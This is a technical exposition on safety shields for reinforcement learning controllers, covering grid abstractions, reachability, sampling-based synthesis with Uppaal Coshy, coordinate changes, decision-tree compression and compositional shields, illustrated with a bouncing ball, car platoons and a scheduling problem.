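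On a grid with cells of side 0.1, however, the environment may move the state to any point of a cell after every step. The smallest gain in distance rounds down to one cell and the longest duration rounds up to one cell, so the walker needs ten steps and runs out of time. Cells of side 0.05 fail in the same way. With side 0.02, a fast step gains at least six cells of distance and takes at most five cells of time, so nine steps suffice, with the time still below 0.92. Brorholt found no allowed action in the initial state at 0.1 or 0.05, but did find one at 0.02. Halving the side multiplies the number of cells by $2^k$, where $k$ is the number of variables, so greater precision requires many more cells when there are many variables.

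### Why no algorithm finds all the edges

Drawing the edges exactly requires deciding, for each cell $c$, action $a$ and cell $c'$, whether $a$ can lead from some state in $c$ to $c'$. This is the reachability problem for hybrid automata, which are like hybrid MDPs but specify only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities. *What's decidable about hybrid automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1995) proved that no algorithm solves this problem, even for timed automata with a single stopwatch. A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks that all run at the same speed, and a stopwatch is a clock that can pause.

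A shield needs to answer reachability questions only for one control period, but limiting the time does not always make them decidable. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem for rectangular automata, in which every variable changes at a rate within fixed bounds and every test compares a variable with a constant. The problem is decidable if no variable ever falls, because any location the automaton can reach within the time limit is then also reachable with a limited number of jumps, which leaves finitely many cases to check. It remains undecidable if variables may both rise and fall, as tank levels do, because the automaton can make any number of jumps in one second and so simulate the whole run of a simple computer in bounded time. An algorithm for reachability would then decide whether an arbitrary program halts,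 which is impossible.

Real plants seldom jump so often. A ball that leaves the ground at more than 1 m/s stays in the air for over 0.2 seconds, so a ball still in play bounces at most once per period. For the action "no hit", the edge from $c$ to $c'$ then amounts to the formula

$$\exists (p,v) \in c:\; F(P,(p,v)) \in c' \;\vee\; \exists \beta \in [0.85, 0.97]\; \exists t \le P\; \exists v':\; F(t,(p,v)) = (0,v') \wedge F(P-t,(0,-\beta v')) \in c' .$$

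The left half describes free flight and the right half a bounce at time $t$. Since the flow is polynomial, a classical procedure by Alfred Tarski decides the formula, though such procedures may take doubly exponential time. If the dynamics contain sines or cosines, the problem becomes undecidable even without many jumps. In the thesis, Brorholt tried to simplify the ball's formula by hand and with the algebra package Maple. He succeeded for free flight, but for the bounce Maple produced intermediate equations hundreds of lines long and no usable answer.

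### Covering every trajectory

One solution is to compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every reachable state but may contain others. *JuliaReach* (Bogomolov, Forets and colleagues, 2019) is a toolbox that does this by covering all trajectories from a given set of initial states with a finite sequence of simple shapes, such as polytopes.

For a linear system $\dot{x} = Ax$, the computation divides the period into short time steps of length $\delta$. The initial set $X_0$, here a cell, moves to $e^{A\delta}X_0$ in one time step. The tool forms the convex hull of these two sets and enlarges it slightly to include the curved paths between them, so that it covers every state the system can reach during the first time step. Repeated multiplication by $e^{A\delta}$, with a correction for uncertain inputs, covers the later steps. Where the cover meets the condition for a jump, such as height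 zero, the tool intersects the two, applies the jump to the intersection and continues from there. The enlargement shrinks roughly with the square of $\delta$, so shorter time steps give a tighter cover but require more computation.

To use this for a shield, one replaces the random loss of speed with the interval of possible losses and draws an edge to every cell that the final set touches. This produces every true edge and some false ones. As with the tank, the false edges can make the shield too restrictive or leave no shield at all, but the theorem still applies.

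### Sampling

The other option is to simulate. Brorholt and colleagues place $n$ evenly spaced points per dimension in each cell, or $n^k$ points in total per cell. They simulate one period from each point for each action and draw an edge from the starting cell to every cell in which a simulation ends. They call this the barbaric method, a term they credit to Oded Maler. The modeller can handle randomness by sampling the random quantity as an extra dimension, or by using its worst value if it is known. For the ball, the worst value is the largest loss of speed at every bounce. The method works for any dynamics that one can simulate.

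Every edge found in this way is real, but some real edges may be missing. For example, suppose a ball is in free flight, the grid has cells of side 0.02, and one cell covers heights from 5.00 to 5.02 metres and velocities from 0.08 to 0.10 m/s. In 0.1 seconds the height changes by $0.1v - 0.049$ metres and the velocity by $-0.981$ m/s. Because the change in height depends on $v$, the square cell becomes a parallelogram. With two samples per dimension, at the corners of the cell, the simulations end in four different cells. A ball that starts at 5.00 metres and 0.085 m/s ends in a fifth, at 4.959 metres and $-0.896$ m/s. A third sample per dimension, midway between the other two, reaches the fifth cell.

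A missing edge does harm only if it leads out of the true winning region while all the edges found by sampling stay inside. The shield may then allow an action that it should forbid, and the theorem no longer guarantees the plant's safety. Brorholt and colleagues tested how often edges are missing by drawing 100 million random states of the ball, simulating a random action from each, and checking whether the grid had the corresponding edge. With three samples per dimension and cells of side 1 or less, the edge was present in more than 99 per cent of cases. However, a run of 120 seconds has 1,200 decisions, so at 99 per cent about a dozen of them would follow an edge that the game does not contain. A better argument for the shield is that neighbouring cells usually have the same allowed actions, so most missing edges change nothing. In the thesis, Brorholt compared a shield computed from 16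 points per square with one computed from 256. They differed in 88 of 520,000 squares, and the shield from 256 points was more restrictive.

### The bouncing-ball experiment

Brorholt and colleagues computed shields for the ball with both methods. They then tested each sampled shield for a million episodes, using a controller that chose actions at random while the shield corrected the unsafe ones. They preferred a random controller because a trained one may have learned to act safely, which would make it a weaker test of the shield.

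| Side of a cell | Method | Setting | Computing time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | sampling | 2 samples per dimension | 1 min 50 s | at least one unsafe run |
| 0.02 | sampling | 4 samples per dimension | 2 min 14 s | no violation |
| 0.01 | sampling | 2 samples per dimension | 16 min 49 s | no violation |
| 0.01 | sampling | 4 samples per dimension | 19 min | no violation |
| 0.01 | sampling | 16 samples per dimension | 56 min 32 s | no violation |
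| 0.01 | JuliaReach | time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | initial state counted as unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach | time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

On the finer grid, sampling with four points per dimension was about 130 times as fast as JuliaReach. The grid has 3.6 million cells and the ball has two actions, so JuliaReach needed 7.2 million queries of 100 time steps each, at about a fiftieth of a second per query. With the longer time step, its reachable sets grew so large that not even the initial state counted as safe. On the coarser grid, JuliaReach could not prove that any safe policy exists, whereas sampling produced a shield in about two minutes. This example also favours JuliaReach because the ball's motion between bounces is linear, and nonlinear systems need methods that take more computation.

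The unsafe run with two samples on the coarser grid shows that losing the proof has practical consequences. Two samples were enough to pass the test on the finer grid, but nobody could have known this beforehand. More samples can also reveal that a grid is too coarse. For a power converter, two samples per dimension yielded a shield on a coarse grid, but with three the initial state was no longer safe.

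The two methods together say more than either does alone. Sampling finds a subset of the true edges, and JuliaReach finds a superset. Fewer edges mean more allowed actions, so in every cell

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{JuliaReach}}(c) \subseteq \mathcal{S}_{\text{exact}}(c) \subseteq \mathcal{S}_{\text{sampled}}(c).$$

Where the sampled shield and the JuliaReach shield allow the same actions, both match the exact shield of the grid. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two and found that they largely coincided, with the JuliaReach shield slightly more restrictive. Only the cells where they differ remain in doubt, and the sampled shield may still be right in some of those. The comparison requires the 41-hour JuliaReach computation, and for larger systems the sampled shield has to rely on tests.

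### What a million clean runs support

Fix a policy and a shield, and let $q$ be the unknown probability that a single run violates the specification. If the runs are independent, the probability that $N$ of them are all clean is $(1-q)^N$. Large values of $q$ make a clean record very unlikely, and one can rule out every $q$ for which this probability falls below a chosen threshold. Uppaal, a modelling and verification tool developed at Aalborg University, computes an interval with confidence $1-\alpha$ by allowing an error of $\alpha/2$ at each end. The upper end for zero violations is the solution of $(1-q)^N = \alpha/2$, which is

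$$q_{\max} = 1 - \left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{N}.$$

For 99 per cent confidence, $\ln(2/0.01)$ is 5.3, so ten thousand runs without a violation bound its probability by 0.00053, and a million by 0.0000053. These bounds come from the Clopper–Pearson interval, which UPPAAL's *Verifying Requirements* describes as conservative because it contains the true probability at least as often as the stated confidence level.

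Brorholt and colleagues report a safety probability of at least 99.9999 per cent for the ball's shields, but supporting that figure would take 5.3 million runs without a safety violation. A million such runs would support 99.9995 per cent, the figure they report for their other systems.

The bound applies to a run of 120 seconds. A year contains 262,800 periods of that length, so a million runs without a violation are still consistent with more than one violation a year. The theorem rules out all violations if the model is right and the edges are complete.

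The bound also holds only for the policy that produced the runs. A shield permits every policy that chooses only allowed actions, and each policy has its own $q$. Suppose a wrongly allowed action causes a violation only after ten particular decisions in a row, with two actions available each time. A controller that chooses uniformly at random makes all ten decisions once in 1,024 attempts on average, but a trained one may make them every time if they earn a high reward.

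The random controller is perhaps not a severe test for the ball. It tries to hit about half of the time, which keeps the ball high and fast, but the danger is when the ball has little energy left. The thesis used a more demanding controller, a "layabout" that never hits unless the shield forces it to. The shield had to make every hit, about 69 in 120 seconds, and no violation occurred. This is useful evidence about one more policy, but a finished policy needs its own test before deployment. The policy also keeps changing during learning, so testing one version doesn't cover the training.

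Some recent work seeks statistical guarantees that do not depend on the policy. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) treats MDPs whose transition probabilities are linear in known features of the state and action. At each update of the shield, the method uses one part of its data to enlarge the safe set and a separate part to certify it. The aim is a set in which every allowed action keeps the system inside for the next step with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. The risk still adds up over time, so with $\epsilon$ at one in a million, a run of 1,200 decisions could fail with a probability of about 0.12 per cent.

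### Uppaal Coshy

The 2023 experiments used sampling code written separately for each model. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates this sampling for any system modelled in Uppaal, including models that call C code. The user states an invariant and lists the variables that span the grid, with bounds and a number of cells for each. For the ball, 1,300 velocity intervals, 550 height intervals and the two locations "in the air" and "stopped" make 1.43 million cells, and the synthesis took 218 seconds with three samples per dimension. A separate algorithm then compresses the result.

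The tool also uses samples to decide which cells are initially safe, and keeps a cell only if all its samples satisfy the invariant. If the model represents a violation with a separate location, as with the stopped ball, one sample per cell is enough to decide this exactly.

A person who knows the ball's model can pick the worst bounce, but Brorholt and colleagues found it difficult to detect random behaviour automatically in a language as rich as Uppaal's. Their tool instead lets the simulator draw random values and repeats each simulation $m$ times. This also works for distributions without a largest value, but it may miss rare outcomes. For the random walk they used sixteen points per cell and $m=20$, or 320 draws per action. If each draw has a 1 per cent chance of landing in a particular cell, all 320 miss it with a probability of about 4 per cent. With 40,000 cells, the tool is likely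 to miss some such edges.

Every grid is bounded, but the ball can leave any grid if the controller hits it often enough. The tool maps all outside states to one extra cell that leads only to itself, and the user decides how to treat that cell. By default, synthesis stops with an error. The user can also declare the outside safe or unsafe, or let the tool decide by sampling states beyond the bounds. For the ball, the samples include an impossible state, with height 22 and velocity 26 in the location "stopped", so the tool classifies the outside as unsafe. The resulting shield forbids hitting the ball when it is already moving very fast. Declaring the outside safe gives a more permissive shield, but the user must then know that the ball can return to the grid safely. In the thesis, Brorholt experimented to find bounds wide enough that every cell near the upper and side edges allowed both actions.

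The user may omit variables from the grid to keep it small. The tool then sets each omitted variable to its initial value whenever it simulates. This is harmless for a counter that only adds up costs, or for a clock that is always zero when the controller decides. *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, UPPAAL's documentation of the query, warns that omitting other variables may produce an invalid strategy.

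In the small tank, for example, suppose the user omits the record of whether the pump is locked, and the pump is initially free to switch. The synthesis then treats the pump as always free and allows the controller to switch it on at level 5, because the level would rise to at most 7 before the pump could be switched off again. In the real tank, the pump must stay on for another step, and the level may reach 9. Sampling more densely does not help, because every simulation starts from the same wrong assumption.

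The tool also drops the requirement of a fixed control period by running each simulation until the controller next has a choice. Brorholt and colleagues demonstrate this with a player who decides at random intervals of 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, and obtain a slightly different shield than with a fixed interval of 0.1 seconds. They tested the shields for the ball, a power converter, the random walk and a water tank in 10,000 runs each and saw no violation. By the formula above, this supports a safety probability of 99.947 per cent for the policies they ran.

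## Making shields small enough to compute and store

The bouncing ball has only two continuous variables, yet Uppaal Coshy's grid for it has 1.43 million cells. A grid with $c$ intervals for each of $k$ variables has $c^k$ cells, so each added variable multiplies the number of cells by $c$. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) divides the state space of a simple vehicle, with two position coordinates and a heading, into ten intervals per variable, which gives 1,000 cells. This grid is still coarse, because its cells are 5 units long, the same distance the vehicle must keep from an obstacle.

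Sampling takes even more computation. With $k$ variables, $c$ intervals per variable, $n$ points per dimension in each cell, $m$ runs per point and $|A|$ actions, a tool has to run $|A|\,m\,(cn)^k$ simulations. For two actions, three points per dimension, one run per point and 100 intervals per variable, that is $2 \cdot 300^k$ simulations, or 180,000 for two variables and 54 million for three.

| Variables | Cells | Simulations | Time at a million simulations per second |
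|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 thousand | 180 thousand | 0.2 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 16 billion | 4.5 hours |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 1.5 quadrillion | 46 years |

With one bit per action and cell, the six-variable shield would also fill 250 gigabytes. Using larger cells often fails because a coarse grid can leave no safe action, as it did for the walker. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* restricts its method to discrete or low-dimensional states because of this growth.

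### Coordinates that follow the motion

A coarse grid often fails because its lines cut across the motion of the system. In their 2024 paper on changing coordinates, Brorholt and colleagues show this with an oscillator whose state $(x,y)$ circles the origin clockwise by 1.2 radians per control period. The state must never enter a disc around the origin, and a state that starts outside the disc never does, because its distance from the origin stays the same.

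A coarse grid, however, can make every state look unsafe. For example, if the unsafe region is a disc of radius 1 and the square from $-2$ to 2 is divided into 16 cells of side 1, the four central cells touch the disc, so they count as unsafe. The first round of the iteration deletes the eight cells that share a side with a central cell, because each contains a state that moves into a central cell. One such state is $(1.05, 0)$, which moves to $(0.38, -0.98)$, a point outside the disc but in a central cell. The four corner cells can lead to those eight, so the second round deletes them too and no cell is left.

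In polar coordinates, with angle $\theta$ and radius $r = \sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, the disc becomes the strip $r \le 1$, whose edge can coincide with a grid line. Each step changes only $\theta$, so a cell beyond the strip leads only to cells with the same range of $r$, and the iteration deletes no cells.

In general, let $f$ map each state to its new coordinates, and let the grid divide the new space. Write $f^{-1}(c)$ for the set of states that $f$ maps into cell $c$. The successors of a cell are then

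$$\mathrm{Post}_f(c,a) = \{\, [f(s')] \;:\; s \in f^{-1}(c),\; T(s,a)(s') > 0 \,\}.$$

To compute a cell's successors, one converts the cell from the new coordinates to the old ones, runs the ordinary model for one period and converts the results back. This avoids rewriting the differential equations. The safety game then works as before, except that the shield looks up the cell $[f(s)]$ instead of $[s]$.

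Brorholt and colleagues prove that this shield is sound for the original system. The proof for ordinary grids needs only one addition. Since $s$ belongs to $f^{-1}([f(s)])$, the successors in the game include the cell $[f(s')]$ of every possible next state $s'$, so an allowed action keeps the run in the winning region $W$.

The proof requires the cells in $W$ to contain only safe states. Brorholt and colleagues count a cell as safe if it lies inside $f(\varphi)$, the image of the safe set. This test is sufficient if $f$ is one-to-one, as they recommend. If $f$ gave a safe and an unsafe state the same coordinates, the test could accept a cell that contains the unsafe one. As with any grid, the theorem also requires every edge to be included, but their implementation finds edges by sampling, which can miss some.

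For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues use the coordinates $(E,v)$, where $E = 9.81p + \tfrac12 v^2$ is the mechanical energy of a ball with mass 1, height $p$ and velocity $v$. Energy is useful because it stays constant in free flight, falls by 6 to 28 per cent at a bounce and rises with a hit. Velocity is also needed because a hit works only from 4 metres up, and a ball with $E = 50$ may be at rest at 5.1 metres or about to strike the ground at 10 m/s. Together they give the height, $p = (E - \tfrac12 v^2)/9.81$. The pair $(E,p)$ does not work because it does not determine whether the ball is rising or falling, and the resulting shield marks every cell as unsafe.

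In free flight, energy stays constant and velocity falls by 0.981 m/s, so a rectangle in $(E,v)$ stays a rectangle and a cell 1 m/s wide leads to just two cells. A grid of 25 energy intervals and 26 velocity intervals is fine enough. It has 650 cells, compared with 520,000 in the original coordinates, and the shield has a similar shape when converted back to those coordinates.

The computing time fell to 1.3 seconds, which Brorholt and colleagues compare with 19 minutes. That comparison probably overstates the speed-up. A grid of 520,000 cells over their bounds has cells of side 0.02, but the computation that took 19 minutes in the 2023 experiments used cells of side 0.01. With cells of side 0.02 and the same number of samples, it took 2 minutes 14 seconds, so for equal grids the speed-up is closer to a hundredfold than to the reported three orders of magnitude.

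The satellite example adds controls to the oscillator. In each period of 0.05 time units, the controller can stay on its circle or change its radius by 1 per cent in either direction. It must avoid several discs and stay within distance 2 of the centre. Polar coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computation time from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds. The gain is smaller than for the ball because each obstacle has a tapering tail of states from which a collision is unavoidable, and these tails need a fine grid in either coordinate system. The polar shield is also more accurate, because the original shield treats a wide ring around the central obstacle as unsafe, although a satellite there can safely stay on its circle.

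The cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, has no known conserved quantity that would help. The controller pushes the cart left or right every 0.02 seconds to keep the pole's angle $\theta$ within 0.2095 radians of upright. The shield needs only $\theta$ and the angular velocity $\omega$, since the cart's position has no effect on whether the pole falls. Brorholt and colleagues looked for a good coordinate in two steps:

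1. They ran the iteration on a grid of 20 by 20 cells and stopped after three rounds. Run to the end, it would have deleted every cell. After three rounds it showed roughly where the shield has to force a push to the left or to the right.
2. For each angle they took the midpoint between these two boundaries, fitted a cubic polynomial $p(\theta) = -141.7\,\theta^3 - 4.55\,\theta$ to the midpoints, and replaced $\omega$ with $\omega - p(\theta)$.

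In the new coordinates the boundaries are nearly flat, and 400 cells are enough where the original grid had 900. The result after three rounds guarantees safety for only three steps, but it is used only to choose $f$. The theorem holds for any $f$ of this kind, so a bad fit can make the shield too restrictive but not unsafe.

The coarser grid did not make the learned controllers less efficient in these tests. Controllers that learned in the original coordinates did best under the transformed shield in all three examples. For the ball, they used an average of 36.6 hits, against 37.6 under the original shield.

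### Storing the shield as a decision tree

The simplest way to store a shield is a table with one entry per cell. At two bits per cell, the ball's 1.43 million cells take up 358 kilobytes. Many small microcontrollers, which often control pumps and converters, have less memory than that. But most of the table is repetition, because neighbouring cells mostly allow the same actions.

A decision tree avoids it. Each inner node compares one variable with a constant, and each leaf holds a set of allowed actions. To make the tree small, Brorholt and colleagues merge cells into larger rectangles, which they call regions, with an algorithm named CAAP (Coarsify Axis-Aligned Partitionings). It starts from one region and extends its upper bounds one step at a time, in a randomly chosen dimension. An extension has to obey three rules:

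- All cells in the extended region allow the same actions.
- The region does not overlap any region that the algorithm has already finished.
- If the region takes over part of an old region, the rest of the old region is still a single rectangle.

If an extension breaks either of the first two rules, the algorithm undoes it and stops extending in that dimension. If it breaks the third, the algorithm tries to extend far enough to include the whole old region, and gives up on the dimension only if this fails. When no dimensions are left, the algorithm moves on to the next region.

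Without the third rule, a merge could leave two or more fragments and increase the number of regions. The rule has no effect on a fresh grid, because a single cell can't be cut. It matters when the algorithm runs again on its own output, which Brorholt and colleagues recommend because the random choices can produce a better result the second time.

The small tank example can be checked by hand. When the pump is free to switch, the table has fourteen entries, which merge into six regions, three for each pump setting. A decision tree with five comparisons stores these regions.

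| System | Cells | Regions | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 571 | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s |

The ball's figure slightly overstates the algorithm's performance, because half of the ball's cells belong to the location "stopped", where everything is unsafe. The savings in memory are smaller than the savings in regions, since a region needs more storage than a table entry. At eight bytes per comparison, a tree with 2,972 leaves would take about 24 kilobytes, a fifteenth of the packed table, and a lookup would take about twelve comparisons if the tree were well balanced. The real tree is somewhat larger, because a tree cannot represent every arrangement of rectangles without splitting some of them.

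The merged shield allows exactly the same actions as the table in every state. Methods that learn a small tree from examples do not ensure this, and a single wrong leaf could allow an unsafe action.

Merging can also be combined with a change of coordinates. With energy as a coordinate, Uppaal Coshy produced a shield of 1,300 cells in 5 seconds, and CAAP reduced it to 79 regions. In the 2024 paper, which used an earlier reduction technique, the ball's shield became a tree of 940 nodes in the original coordinates and 49 in the new ones. The new coordinates therefore make the shield 19 times smaller after compression, compared with 800 times smaller before it. They help most in computing the shield, because merging can begin only after the whole grid is finished.

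### One shield per component

Better coordinates and smaller trees don't help much when there are many variables. A line of ten cars has ten velocities and nine distances. If the model allows 16 velocities per car and 199 distances between neighbours, two cars have about 51,000 states, three have about 162 million, and ten have about $5 \times 10^{32}$.

Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) study a platoon of cars in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. Every car except the front one has a controller that chooses an acceleration of $-2$, 0 or 2 m/s² once a second. Each controller observes its own car's velocity, the velocity of the car ahead and the distance between them, which must stay between 0 and 200 metres. Brorholt and colleagues compute a separate shield for each controller from these three variables, instead of one shield for the whole platoon.

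A car's local model allows a move if some move of the whole platoon would look like it to that car. A local state counts as safe only if every matching state of the whole system is safe. This second condition is needed when, for example, two agents can each be in state 0 or 1 and only the combination $(1,1)$ is forbidden. If each agent counted its state 1 as safe because the other might be in 0, both could move to 1.

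At first, this approach gives no shield for the platoon. If two cars collide, both stop, and a stationary car cannot keep its distance from the car ahead. No car can prevent the car behind from hitting it, so only the last car can guarantee its own distance. The solution is to assume, as human drivers do, that the car behind will brake.

Formally, each agent $i$ has a requirement $\varphi_i$, and together the requirements imply the global one. The agents have a fixed order, and agent $i$ may assume only $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_{i-1}$. Write $M[\varphi]$ for the model $M$ with only the moves that the most permissive shield for $\varphi$ allows. The theorem has one condition for each agent:

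$$\text{the shield of agent } i \text{ enforces } \varphi_i \text{ in its local view of } M[\varphi_1 \cap \dots \cap \varphi_{i-1}].$$

If the shields always leave at least one joint action, together they enforce every $\varphi_i$. The proof is by induction over the agents. Agent 1's shield relies on no assumptions. For agent $i$, suppose the shields of agents 1 to $i-1$ enforce their requirements. The most permissive shield for those requirements allows everything these shields allow, so the model used for agent $i$ includes every move possible in the real system. Removing moves cannot cause a violation, so agent $i$'s shield also enforces $\varphi_i$ in the real system.

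The order prevents circular reasoning. If agent 1 guaranteed its requirement only as long as agent 2 met its own, and vice versa, both could fail at the same moment without either breaking its guarantee. In the platoon, the cars are numbered from the back, so each car relies on those behind it, and the last car relies on no other car.

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a joint shield for a platoon of three cars, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 per cent of the work done. When they cut the maximum distance between cars from 200 to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full range, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and copies of it were enough for a platoon of ten because all the cars have the same task.

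The other example is a chemical plant with ten production units, each with a tank that must not overflow. Units 9 and 10 must also never run dry, because they supply the consumers. Unit 9 cannot ensure this alone, since its one external supplier delivers too little to meet peak demand. So every unit must guarantee that its tank never runs dry, and each relies on the units upstream. Computing the shields took less than a second.

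The shields also make learning easier. Once no car can run into the one ahead, a car's observations no longer depend on the cars behind it. The controllers can then learn one after another, starting at the front, and each trains behind cars that already behave as they will in operation. Scored by total distance, where lower is better, this cascading method reached 26,435 for ten cars. A central controller that chose all accelerations at once scored 71,871, little better than random driving. MAPPO, a deep learning method for several agents, reached 16,854 in its best run without a shield, but its cars drove so close together that they risked a crash.

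Separate shields forbid some joint actions that would be safe. A person must also find suitable requirements for them, a task Brorholt and colleagues call an art. Their experiments used discretised models, and they leave continuous systems to future work.

An earlier method by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, described in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, has no such requirements. It starts from a finished joint shield, picks one safe joint action for each state, and then adds actions for individual agents as long as every combination remains safe. For two agents on a grid map, the joint shield allowed an average of 23.30 joint actions per state, and the separate shields allowed 22.07. The agents lose little freedom and no longer have to communicate. But the joint shield had 71,130 states for two agents, and its size tends to grow exponentially with the number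 of agents.

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows circular assumptions by checking all the agents' requirements together. The method searches for a region of joint states where each agent has a set of actions, and any combination of actions from these sets meets all the requirements and keeps the agents in the region. In one test, a runner has to pass through doors that stay open only while two other agents stand on pressure plates. The runner's shield can let it through only if the other agents are guaranteed to stay on the plates. Because the check covers the states of all agents at once, the method allows this coordination but does not make the computation smaller.

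### Splitting the task of a single agent

A single agent can also have too many states for one shield, especially if it cannot observe its state exactly. Its shield then has to work with the set of states the agent might be in, and $N$ states have $2^N - 1$ such sets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the state space into parts, such as the quadrants of a map, and computes a shield for each. Every part also includes the states just across its border, where its model ends. At run time, the agent may take an action only if the shield of every part it might be in allows that action.

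The combined shield provably never lets the agent enter a forbidden state if the parts cover all states and each part accounts for the initial states inside it. The agent could still be left with no available action, because it could cross a border into a state that is not forbidden but has no safe continuation. Treating every entry point as a possible initial state of the next part makes the synthesis check these states too. Carr and colleagues do this for parts that have no initial states of their own.

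For a pursuit task with 49,235 states, the undivided computation hit the time limit of 100,000 seconds, while the divided one took 4,601 seconds. On the smallest map, with 37 states, the divided computation took 2 seconds and the undivided one took 1. Carr and colleagues say that dividing the computation makes it possible to handle environments two orders of magnitude larger. Among the models whose full size they list, the increase is closer to a factor of five, since the largest one solved without division had 10,368 states.

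Agents trained with the divided shields had no safety violations, whereas unshielded agents averaged 3,153 during training. The divided shields were less helpful in guiding the agent to its goal during training, when 75 per cent of runs succeeded, against 90 per cent with an undivided shield. After training, both reached 95 per cent. Carr and colleagues chose the divisions by hand to fit the symmetries of each map. They suggest that clustering algorithms could find divisions automatically by identifying parts of the transition graph with few connections between them.

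## Learning the best policy the shield allows

A designer without a shield can still discourage violations by charging the learner a penalty $D$ for each one. The learner then treats the penalty like any other cost. Suppose an unsafe action saves $\Delta$ compared with the best safe one and leads to a violation with probability $p$. A learner that minimises expected cost takes the unsafe action whenever

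$$\Delta > p\,D.$$

With a penalty of 1,000 for failure in the bouncing ball example, the agent does better by skipping any hit if doing so raises the probability of failure by less than one in a thousand.

A scheduling problem in *On Time with Minimal Expected Cost!* (David, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) shows that no finite penalty removes this incentive. A process has to finish within 210 time units. Its first step takes between 0 and 100 units and costs nothing. The controller then picks one of three ways to finish. Every duration is uniformly distributed over its range.

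| Option | Duration | Cost per time unit | Expected cost | Sure to be on time if the first step took at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 20 to 140 | 2 | 160 | 70 |
| medium | 60 to 120 | 3 | 270 | 90 |
| fast | 90 to 100 | 4 | 380 | 100 |

Suppose the first step took $t$ units, with $t$ slightly above 70. The cheap option misses the deadline with probability $(t-70)/120$ and saves 110 compared with the medium one. When $t$ is close enough to 70, the saving exceeds the expected penalty however large $D$ is. The learner therefore chooses the cheap option up to $t = 70 + 13{,}200/D$ and, by the same calculation, the medium option from there up to $t = 90 + 6{,}600/D$. For $D \ge 1{,}000$, a fraction $10{,}890/D^2$ of all runs then misses the deadline, which is 1.1 per cent for $D = 1{,}000$ and about one run in 9,200 for $D = 10{,}000$.

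Very large penalties also make learning harder, because the learner finds out about a penalty only when a violation happens. If an action fails once in a million times and the learner tries it 10,000 times, it has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing a failure and recording the action as harmless. If it does see one, that sample dominates its estimate. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot to visit the coloured regions of a 9-by-9 grid without hitting walls or lingering on bombs. With large penalties and no shield, it never reached the reward the other learners achieved.

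### What the shield and the learner guarantee together

In the scheduling problem, the most permissive shield allows the cheap option only if the first step took at most 70 units, and the medium option only if it took at most 90. The best policy under this shield takes the cheapest allowed option each time. It always meets the deadline, and its expected cost is $0.7 \cdot 160 + 0.2 \cdot 270 + 0.1 \cdot 380 = 204$. Without a deadline, the minimum expected cost would be 160, so the guarantee adds 44. Synthesis alone, using Uppaal Tiga, the Uppaal tool that solves timed games, returns a policy that always takes the fast option, which is just as safe but costs 380.

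A learner behind a shield should end up at 204 because removing actions from an MDP leaves another MDP. The remaining actions keep their transition probabilities and rewards, and every state in the winning region keeps at least one action. Any learning algorithm that provably converges on MDPs therefore converges on the shielded one too.

Tabular Q-learning is the standard example. It stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it updates

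$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{S}(s')} Q(s',a')\Bigr).$$

The only change from the textbook rule is that the maximum covers the allowed actions instead of all actions. The estimates converge to the true values if there are finitely many states, the learner tries every allowed action in every state infinitely often, and the step size $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable rate. The policy that always takes the allowed action with the highest value then maximises $J(\pi)$ over $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$, the set of policies that the shield permits.

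It remains to compare $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ with the set $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ of policies that violate the specification with probability zero. If the shield's model contains every transition that the plant can make, the correctness theorem for shields gives $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}} \subseteq \Pi_{\text{safe}}$, and therefore

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}} J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{safe}}} J(\pi).$$

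The two sides are equal if the model also contains no transition that the plant cannot make and the shield is the most permissive one. An action outside $\mathcal{S}(s)$ can lead out of the winning region, to states from which the environment can force a violation in finitely many steps. In a finite MDP each of the transitions involved has positive probability, so no policy in $\Pi_{\text{safe}}$ ever takes such an action. This argument requires the tolerated failure probability to be exactly zero, because with a positive one, actions can no longer be judged separately.

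Safety is guaranteed from the first step of training, but optimality only in the limit. If training stops early, the policy is safe but may be far from the best one.

### Where the argument can fail

A conservative model makes the inequality strict. Suppose the shield for the scheduling problem records the duration of the first step only in cells of 20 time units. The cell from 60 to 80 includes durations for which the cheap option may be late, so the shield forbids that option there. For the same reason, it forbids the medium option from 80 to 100. The learner still converges, but to an expected cost of $0.6 \cdot 160 + 0.2 \cdot 270 + 0.2 \cdot 380 = 226$ instead of 204. The learning curve does not show this difference, because the learner never tries the forbidden options.

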